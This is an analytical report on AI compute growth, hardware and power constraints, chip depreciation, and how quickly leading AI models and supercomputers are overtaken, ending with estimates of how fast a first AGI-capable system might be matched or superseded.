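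The memory shortage of 2026 affected ordinary memory as well as HBM. The same few manufacturers make both on shared production lines, so making more of one leaves less capacity for the other. As a result, a cloud company could have AI chips on order and still struggle to afford the servers to house them.

Building more factories would solve this, but it would take a long time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each kind of expansion takes.

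| Expansion | Computing investment at which it becomes necessary | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips for an existing data centre | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Adding equipment to an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

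A chip factory approved in late 2026 would thus reach full production around 2031. The same commenter estimated that AI chip output was growing about 1.65-fold a year. If TSMC's advanced lines didn't expand, AI chips would fill them by 2030 or 2031, and another commenter expected trouble as early as 2028. Manufacturers have good reason to expand because their customers have signed contracts years ahead. Google alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which include energy as well as equipment.

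Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

### Electricity and construction

The world has enough electricity to sustain the growth. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calculates that if AI's consumption doubled every year, it would reach 640 terawatt-hours in 2030. That would be about 2.4% of what the world is likely to use by then. But getting several gigawatts to one place within a few years is hard.

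The largest sites are now approaching one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. The highest power draw of any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, one site would draw 9 gigawatts around the middle of 2029, a year earlier than Pilz and colleagues projected. They considered 2 gigawatts in 2028 feasible but expected a 9-gigawatt site to run into slow permits, equipment shortages and local opposition.

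A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Companies can work on several gigawatts at once and open a large site one building at a time, so nine gigawatts doesn't have to take nine times as long. The power supply can take longer than the buildings. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. A site that relies on the public grid also has to wait for the local utility to study its request and strengthen the lines, often behind other large customers who applied earlier.

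Companies can avoid that queue by generating electricity on site. *AI in 2030* mentions off-grid gas plants, and solar panels with batteries, as ways to add power quickly. Both usually cost more than a grid connection. But electricity is less than a tenth of the cost of running an H100, so an owner whose chips would otherwise sit idle can afford to pay double for it.

Developers can also spread their chips over several sites, and some training runs already span more than one. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it meets that forecast, it will have more power in total than the 9-gigawatt machine projected for 2030, two or three years early and without any single site of that size. Electricity may well stop anyone from building such a machine by 2030, but that would limit one developer's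 total computing much less than Pilz and colleagues' projection suggests.

### Four ways the next decade could go

The amount of AI computing sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, through higher spending and better performance per dollar. The table shows what happens if this continues for ten years, if spending stops growing (after inflation), or if spending settles at a fixed share of a world economy that grows by 3% a year.

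| Case | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and performance per dollar both keep growing | 2.5× | 98× | 9,500× |
| Fixed share of the economy, performance per dollar up 49% a year | 1.53× | 8.5× | 72× |
| Flat spending, performance per dollar up 49% a year | 1.49× | 7.3× | 54× |
| Fixed share of the economy, performance per dollar up 32% a year | 1.36× | 4.6× | 22× |
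| Flat spending, performance per dollar up 32% a year | 1.32× | 4.0× | 16× |

An ordinary economy could not support the 9,500-fold case. Even if performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 177-fold, from about $1 trillion a year to $177 trillion, which is more than the world is likely to produce in 2036. It would also take too much electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts were 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so the total was around 15 gigawatts. If computing grew 9,500-fold and chips became 40% more efficient every year, AI would need about 5,000 gigawatts, nearly twice the world's average electricity use today.

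If spending on chips stays flat, the power supply is much less of a constraint. Performance per watt has been improving almost as fast as performance per dollar, so a company that spends the same amount every year buys chips that draw roughly as much power as the previous year's.

Spending a fixed share of the economy hardly differs from flat spending, because an economy growing 3% a year expands by only about a third in a decade. If AI raised economic growth to 10% a year, the 72-fold case would become about 140-fold. Faster economic growth is the main way AI could pay for its own expansion, but the result would still be far short of 9,500-fold.

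Growth will probably slow partway through the decade. In one scenario, the amount of computing bought each year grows 2.5-fold annually for three more years, and spending then stays at a fixed share of the economy. After ten years, annual purchases would be about 310 times today's level if performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, and about 130 times if it grew by 32%. Spending would reach roughly 4–6% of world output by the third year. This scenario may be too optimistic, because spending would have to grow by 70–90% in 2027, faster than either forecast for the big four.

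If spending stopped growing, the effects would take a while to appear, because these multiples describe new purchases and the chips that companies already own keep working. If spending froze after a period of 2.5-fold growth and performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, the total computing power in use would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, before settling towards 1.49-fold. Over ten years, with each chip lasting six years, the total would grow about 90-fold.

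The leading developers could also keep growing for longer than the industry does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If their computing grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year.

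### Forecasts of when growth slows

Forecasters who agree on most of these numbers still disagree about the date, mainly because they make different assumptions about investors.

Epoch AI has been among the most confident that growth will last until 2030. In 2024 it judged that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much training compute as the largest models at the time. The projection relies on AI companies' revenue continuing to roughly triple each year, and on spending plans that already matched the growth trend up to 2028.

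The machine that Pilz and colleagues projected for 2030 would barely be big enough for the 2024 forecast. At 40% utilisation, it would need about 290 days to do 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 145 days in 8-bit. A run 1,000 times the size of Grok 4's would take two and a half times as long, so it would have to use several sites, smaller number formats or both. If runs grew four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, they would reach 3–6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2028. If the largest run by then is below 10²⁸ FLOP, the forecast has failed. Outsiders may not be able to tell, though, because companies have published little about their training compute since early 2025.

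Another Epoch AI analysis, on lead times, predicts a much earlier slowdown. It assumes that investors will pay for a tenfold expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Each tenfold step also takes about a year longer than the one before, because successive steps require new data centres, then power plants, then chip factories. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing in 2025. If that kept growing 2.2-fold a year, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits delay this to 2035.

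The size of that delay is doubtful. A trillion dollars is less than two tenfold steps from $15 billion, so an extra year per step would account for only about two of the five years. The rest comes from letting the delays accumulate, and the extra wait is eight months in one part of the essay and a year in another. Hyperion is also now expected sooner than the essay's date of late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, so its spending growth has sped up. Investors in 2026 didn't wait for each step to pay off, though a fall like the one in Alphabet's shares might make them start.

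Nesov (2025) estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that the computing power of the leading training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from the one that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to the one OpenAI planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Performance per dollar rose only about 1.4-fold a year, so the cost of a system rose about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system costing $22–28 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing about $140 billion in 2028 and one costing $770 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 system borderline plausible, but thinks nobody will fund the 2030 system unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once funding stops growing, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022–2028 would take another 22 years.

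Commenters suggested several ways in which Nesov may have been too pessimistic. If competition removed most of Nvidia's profit margin, buyers would get a large one-off price cut. Nesov replied that this would shorten the 22 years by at most 2.8. The commenter who had estimated TSMC's capacity argued that factories would keep expanding, so computing would grow about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Another pointed out that AI progress lags behind computing because developers need time to learn how to use larger machines. If hardware growth slowed sharply by 2029, the effect on AI might not be obvious until 2031 or 2032.

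Nesov's forecast will be wrong if a company pays well over $140 billion for a training system by 2029 without a dramatic change in the economy. SpaceX's plan for 2027, if it goes ahead, would come close to that price within a year. The forecast would also be wrong if AI became the commercial success he describes, and Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 is the best evidence so far that it might.

### Would slower hardware mean slower AI?

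The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown even if developers get all the hardware they want. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that every known way of turning more computing into better AI is running out. Developers can train on more text, but good text is running short. They can use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks that software can check, but he thought this had room for perhaps a hundredfold more computing at most. They can also let a model compute for longer on each question, but that makes every answer more expensive. Ord guesses that the boost from extra computing will matter about half as much as it has since 2020, with "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

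Ord says that someone may find another method, as developers did with reinforcement learning, and that he can't predict when. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If it keeps rising at that rate through 2028 without a new method, Ord will have been wrong. The same rise with a new method would show only that he was right to allow for one.

Even if spending settled at a fixed share of the economy, better algorithms and hardware would give developers the equivalent of ten times as much computing every 1.6 years, according to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a reply posted on LessWrong. Better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, and better hardware multiplies that gain by 1.4.

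That reply treats better algorithms as independent of hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. They measure AI progress by the time horizon, a figure from the research group METR: the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their model starts from two relationships:

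time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in compute for experiments

F is a function that the authors infer from the data. λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The time horizon and computing both grew at steady rates, which fits the model only if a given percentage increase in effective computing always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. If training and experiments keep their shares of a developer's computing, everything then depends on one quantity:

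growth in time horizon = constant × growth in compute

If growth in computing halves, growth in the time horizon also halves, because the algorithms improve more slowly too. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which computing grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. In their projection, the first system that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for the 80% standard because AI reaches it later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

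In OpenAI's data, computing and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held and spending stayed flat, the time horizon would double about every 1.7 years with performance per dollar rising by 49% a year, or every 2.5 years with it rising by 32%.

The evidence for a fixed link is thin. The paper tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had been trained, but the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The paper doesn't present this evidence as decisive.

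Epoch AI's index also gives some reason to doubt the link between computing and ability. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The training compute of leading language models grew about fivefold a year on the long-run trend, so the new training method seems to have more than doubled the pace of progress without a matching jump in hardware. The index isn't the same measure as the time horizon, but a steady relationship between computing and ability should have shown up in both.

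Whitfill and colleagues also assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that a shortage of chips no longer holds research back. If research depends on labour as well as computing, their result still holds when both grow at similar rates, but it fails if AI systems can supply large amounts of research labour while the supply of chips is almost flat. The clearest test would be a developer whose computing stops growing for a year or two. If its algorithms keep improving as fast as before, hardware growth matters less than the model assumes.

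## How quickly are leading systems superseded today?

The best AI model typically loses first place within about two months, and the largest AI supercomputer within a year. Chips stay useful for much longer, because their owners can keep renting them out after better ones appear.

### The largest machines

| Largest known AI supercomputer | In the lead from | Time at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Summit (US government) | January 2019 or earlier | Perhaps until 2021 |
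| Colossus (xAI) | September 2024 | About 9 months |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | June 2025 | About 11 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Less than 6 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | November 2026 or earlier | Still leading |

The early part of this list is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were far larger than the later trend would suggest. They could not tell whether these remained the largest until 2021 or whether their data lacked newer ones. Companies also disclosed little about the clusters that trained GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the order of the leaders before Colossus is hard to establish.

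Owners can also extend a site that already leads, as Amazon did at New Carlisle. Including extensions, Epoch AI counted ten new records between August 2024 and May 2026, or about one every two months. Colossus 2 may hold the lead longer than its predecessors did, since Epoch AI expects nothing much larger until the second half of 2027.

A machine that loses the lead usually stays in use. Anthropic now uses Colossus, and scientific supercomputers typically work for five to seven years.

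### When does it pay to retire a chip?

The owner of an old chip has already paid for it, so it is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity, space and upkeep cost.

Electricity and the building cost roughly 23 cents an hour for an H100. The rent was about $2.35 an hour under a one-year contract signed in March 2026, so it could fall by 90% before the owner would save money by switching the chip off. If competition from newer chips cut the rent as fast as performance per dollar has been rising (49% a year), that fall would take almost six years, and the H100 would then be about ten years old.

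An owner may retire a chip sooner to make room for a better one. Suppose an old chip earns $2 an hour after running costs and a new one would earn $5, but buying and financing the new one costs $2.50 an hour. Replacing the old chip adds 50 cents an hour. But if the owner has room for both, it makes sense to keep the old chip too.

Many old chips sit in buildings that can't power or cool new ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, a server with eight A100s draws 6.5 kilowatts and needs only air cooling. Three of these servers fit within the 20 kilowatts per rack that older data centres were designed for. A Blackwell rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so the owner would have to rebuild the power supply and cooling before installing one.

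### The dispute over depreciation

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. An H100, with its share of the server and network, costs about $44,600. A company that expects to use it for six years records a cost of $7,400 a year, while one that expects to use it for three years records $14,900. The total is the same either way, but the longer period makes early profits look higher.

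In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused the big cloud companies of depreciating their chips too slowly. They assumed a useful life of five or six years, while he thought it was two or three. He estimated that this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Many companies lengthened their depreciation periods between 2020 and 2024. Amazon then shortened the period for some of its servers in 2025, while Meta extended its own, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they actually use them. Burry stood by his analysis, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025).

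The evidence since then favours a longer working life. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. It had earlier re-rented a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price. Amazon's cloud division says it has never retired an A100 server, and Google says its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs are fully used, according to ServerNews' *AWS*. ServerNews adds that both companies have an interest in reassuring investors. But the rise in H100 rents during 2026, which *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) also reports, supports the same conclusion.

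Cloud companies' retirement dates also suggest that GPUs last more than three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's cloud retired its last P100s in September 2026, after nine years by his count. Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the older K80 after about seven.

Few of these chips wear out. Staff at a US university computing centre replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. These rates are imprecise because they come from only six replacements, but they are far below the 9% annual failure rate often inferred from Meta's record of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, most of which a restart can fix.

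Software can end a chip's useful life before the hardware fails. In August 2025, Nvidia stopped supporting the V100's generation in a new version of CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its chips, and Microsoft retired the V100 from its cloud the following month. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in October 2026 that software updates had extended the life of the company's GPUs from about four years to eight or more, as ixbt.com reported in *Nvidia* (2026).

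Burry was probably wrong that the chips would be useless after two or three years, but his wider claim that companies overstate their profits is harder to dismiss. A chip can lose much of its value while still in full use. Amazon cut its A100 price by a third in June 2025, before the shortage of 2026. Zeoli argues that a GPU earns most of its money early in its life, while companies usually record the same depreciation every year. If so, companies can be right that a chip lasts six years and still overstate their early profits.

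The good prices for old chips also come from a period of scarcity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. CoreWeave's finance chief said only a very limited share of its fleet was coming up for renewal, so the new contracts don't show what the rest would fetch. *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026) reports that Burry has since warned that weak demand for AI computing could spread losses through the financial system. A real test of his argument would need a year or two of plentiful chips.

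### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI tracks which language model has the highest score on its capabilities index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more leaders followed by June 2026. Of these 17 models, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

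The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents this as a sign of much fiercer competition, with smaller and more frequent improvements. Many are very small. Epoch AI counts any model with a higher estimated score as the new leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. GPT-5 led for 61 days until GPT-5 Pro beat it by 0.5 points, although the uncertainty range for each score is at least nine points wide.

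Some new leaders also come from the same company as the old one. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro are both OpenAI models, as are o1-mini and o1, which led consecutively for a total of 194 days. Competitors therefore took more than six months to regain the lead from OpenAI, although o1-mini and o1 are counted as two leaders that each lasted about three months.

The index has recently risen 14 points a year, or about two points every seven weeks. A user would be more likely to notice the nearly nine-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Judged by improvements that users are likely to notice, leading models are still superseded quickly, but in months rather than weeks.

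### How soon can others match a leading model?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its previous estimate.

The four-month figure depends on a generous test. For each day, the researchers found the best open model and the most recent closed leader that was not significantly better than it. When they instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was eight points, or almost seven months of progress at the recent pace.

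Open models may lag by more than six months. They tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, so the best model may be further ahead than the index shows.

The capabilities of leading models take longer to reach home computers, which can only run small models. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best model that could run on a single gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

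| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several benchmarks combined) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest when people judge the answers, possibly because developers tune small models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that the lag in everyday use could be longer than its estimate.

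Memory is the main limit on which models a home computer can run. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, enough for a model with about 40 billion parameters stored as 4-bit numbers, plus working memory for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which more than doubles the working memory and leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters.

Better hardware raised the limit from about 27 billion parameters on the previous card, the RTX 4090, but small models have improved far more than the cards have. GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on GPQA-Diamond in June 2023. Ten months later Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33% with 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many. Phi-3 Medium still did worse than GPT-4 in the LM Arena votes, where no small model matched GPT-4 until Google's Gemma 2 27B did in June 2024.

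A more recent forecast implies a longer lag. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, a leading open model from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scores slightly below the best closed models of November 2025, so a home computer would be about two years behind. Osman called his forecast conservative.

### The price of a fixed ability

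Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of computing fell much more slowly, which suggests that hardware is not the main reason cheaper systems catch up.

They multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time. They then fitted this equation to the results:

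log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

The score is on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. In their main analysis, the researchers kept only models that were better or cheaper than every earlier model, since few buyers would choose the rest.

To separate the causes, the researchers fitted the equation to open models alone. Any company can offer an open model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster across all models than across open ones, that suggests sellers of closed models are cutting their profit margins. The researchers then removed the effect of hardware, assuming its cost fell 30% a year, and attributed the rest of the fall to better algorithms. The competition figures below are calculated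 from their results.

| Yearly fall in the price of a given score | GPQA-Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| More competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Hardware's share of the fall | 21% | 15% |

Replacing their hardware figure with Epoch AI's 49% annual gain in chip performance per dollar hardly changes the result. Better algorithms would still cut the cost of reaching a given score to about a third each year.

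The estimate for algorithms is much less certain than the table suggests. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA-Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. The estimate also includes everything the researchers did not measure separately, such as better training data and small models that learn from the answers of larger ones. When the researchers include every open model, even those that were worse value than an existing rival, the price of reaching a given GPQA-Diamond score falls only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than better hardware alone should have produced.

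Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of threefold a year with a study of AI on local devices, which found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency after removing the effect of hardware. But that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, which is about 1.8-fold a year, so it supports their estimate less than they suggest.

### Is a completed task still getting cheaper?

Earlier estimates of how quickly prices were falling were much higher, partly because they measured the price per token. Epoch AI reported that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues report that the rates in that analysis ranged from tenfold to 1,000-fold a year.

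The price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Epoch AI has found that the average answer from a reasoning model becomes five times as long each year. If the price per token falls tenfold in a year, the cost of an average answer therefore falls only by half.

There is good evidence that answers to science and mathematics questions are getting cheaper, but the evidence for longer tasks is weak. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of achieving a given score fell 4.7-fold a year. They had only 13 data points, and the confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%. Their data also end before chip rents rose in 2026, which made all models more expensive to run.

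The price of running whichever model scores highest on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because such models are larger and generate more tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, about half the improvement among the best-value models disappeared once the researchers held the price constant. A new top model may therefore beat the old one only at a higher price, and the old model can remain the better choice for many tasks.

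### Does the largest computer produce the best model?

More computing has helped developers build better models, but it doesn't guarantee the lead. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after a record training run, but OpenAI's o3-pro stayed at the top of the index until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about an eighth as much training compute as Grok 4.

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model that scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about one-eightieth of the training compute. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but the Grok 4 estimate would have to be about 80 times too high for the two models to have used the same amount. Developers can also train a new model on a larger model's answers, and the larger model's training compute isn't counted in the new model's total.

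Leading models also change much more often than leading machines. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the title of largest known site passed to a different owner twice, while more than a dozen models ranked first on the index. Developers can train several models on the same machines, so most of these changes in the top model did not require a larger machine.

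## Would an AGI-capable system be quickly superseded?

Developers already overtake each other's best models within weeks or months. The argument that the first AGI-capable system would lose its lead just as quickly has four steps:

1. With the right software, some amount of computing is enough to do most intellectual work at human level.
2. The computing that developers can afford keeps growing fast.
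3. More computing makes such a system more capable, and cheaper computing lets more people build one.
4. Someone will therefore soon overtake the first AGI-capable system, or match it for less money.

Steady exponential growth eventually closes any fixed gap, so the dispute is mostly about how long that takes. It could take two years or twenty, depending on the size of the gap, the rate of growth and who can make use of that growth.

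### Early versions of the argument

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence*, came close to this argument. He expected faster hardware to improve a human-level AI even without changes to its software. If the owner moved it to a processor twice as fast after 18 months, it would think twice as fast. A few more doublings would produce "weak superintelligence", a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster.

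That passage describes an owner upgrading one AI, not a rival overtaking it. Bostrom expected the world's best supercomputers to reach human-level power first, and thought AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten more years for equally powerful machines. A later essay on his website, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, puts the delay at only a few years.

The upgrade Bostrom described stopped being available about six years later, when clock speeds levelled off. He had already noticed in 2000 that supercomputers were gaining power from more processors rather than faster ones, and he added a postscript redefining Moore's law as growth in the amount of computing a fixed sum buys. Under that definition, his forecast of total computing still holds, but his forecast of faster thinking doesn't, because twice as many chips can run two copies of an AI but not necessarily one copy twice as fast.

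Bostrom badly underestimated how much more computing extra money could buy. The US government had ordered a $94 million machine that would do 3 trillion operations a second, and he concluded that even a large increase in funding would buy only a little more computing in the short term. Between 2019 and 2025, buyers of leading AI machines raised their budgets about fiftyfold.

Other early writers mainly asked when human-level AI would arrive. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument made by several AI researchers and commentators that hardware more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within decades, that the software would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. One of those they named, the roboticist Hans Moravec, had predicted in *When will computer hardware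 match the human brain* (1998) that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the writer Gwern argues that governments could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole brain on a computer, by regulating chip factories.

### How long the wait would be

If computing grows by the same factor every year, the time needed to close a gap is:

waiting time = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth factor)

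Suppose the first AGI-capable system runs on the largest machine of its day, and a successor needs ten times as much computing. At 2.5-fold growth a year, developers will have a machine large enough for the successor after ln(10) / ln(2.5), or about 2.5 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the wait at other growth rates.

| Yearly growth | What has to continue | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
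|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Larger budgets and better chips | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 1.49× | Better chips, at the rate of 2023–2025 | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 1.32× | Better chips, at the longer-run rate | 8.3 years | 16.6 years |
| 4.5× (1.49 × 3) | Better chips, and algorithms three times as efficient each year | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

The wait is 2.5 years only if someone keeps paying for ever larger machines. If budgets only keep pace with inflation, it rises to between 5.8 and 8.3 years. Neither calculation covers how much better the successor will be, and a machine ten times as large might produce a system that users can hardly tell from the old one.

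The hundredfold column is more useful for a rival who wants to match the first system with a hundredth of its budget. With better chips alone, the rival would need 11.5 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, it would need only about three. This assumes the rival learns of each improvement as soon as the leader does, has staff who can use it, and keeps the same budget. The threefold figure is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a range of 1.5- to 6.8-fold a year from the price of graduate-level science answers, which would make the wait between two and almost six years.

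Past training costs fell at a similar pace. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price. Costs fell 3.8-fold a year in the first case and 3.2-fold in the second. At those rates, a rival with a hundredth of the original budget would need three and a half to four years to catch up. Both examples involve copying something that others had already shown to be possible, as a rival would be doing after the first AGI-capable system appeared.

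### How much computing is enough?

The formula needs a starting point, and nobody knows how much computing an AGI-capable system requires. Most early estimates were based on the brain. Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the bits per signal, and got 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec compared the retina with programs that do a similar job and scaled the result up to the whole brain, which gave 10¹⁴.

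The table converts three published ranges into numbers of H100 chips, assuming each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2.35 an hour, the contract price in March 2026. It leaves out memory and the time chips spend waiting for data, and the estimates don't all count the same kind of operation.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s needed | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, human-level AI | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 1 (a tenth of its speed) to 100 | $2.35 to $235 |
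| *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines*, human-level AI | 10¹⁶ to 10²² | 10 to 10 million | $24 to $24 million |
| Gwern, brain emulation | 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ | 1,000 to 10²⁸ | $2,350 and up |

If Bostrom's range is right, thousands of organisations already have enough hardware and lack only the software. He predicted that supercomputers would reach the bottom of the range between 2004 and 2008, and the top between 2015 and 2024. Both predictions were correct, as IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005 and Summit had passed 10¹⁷ by June 2018. Neither machine produced human-level AI, so either the estimates were too low or the software was the harder part.

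The middle row comes from a 2017 blog post, *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines*, which predicted that organisations would wait until a human-level system cost $100,000 to $1 million an hour to run. At that price, it would compete with few human workers. Reaching $100 an hour would require the cost to fall by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. That would take 17 to 23 years with chips alone improving 49% a year, or about five to six years if algorithms also improved threefold annually. The first AGI-capable system might therefore show that AI can do the work but be too expensive to use for most of it, and cheaper versions would matter far more to the economy.

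The compute requirement also falls as algorithms improve, and it differs between tasks. A system might do legal research at human level years before it can run a laboratory. In that case, each new system would do somewhat more than the last, and there would be no single first AGI-capable system to supersede.

### The owner can upgrade too

A better system may well replace the first AGI-capable one within a few years, but the same owner could build both. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" gives everyone more performance for the same money. By the time a small developer matches the leader's old system, the leader can have a much better one.

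A rival with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs about three years to match the original system. If neither budget changes, the rival stays about three years behind indefinitely. But the hardware cost of leading machines has been growing 1.92-fold a year. If the leader keeps that up and the rival's budget stays fixed, the leader will be spending about 740 times as much as the rival by the time the rival matches the original system. The leader will then have lost its monopoly on that level of capability, but its lead will have grown, because the rival will need another 4.4 years to match the system the leader has by then.

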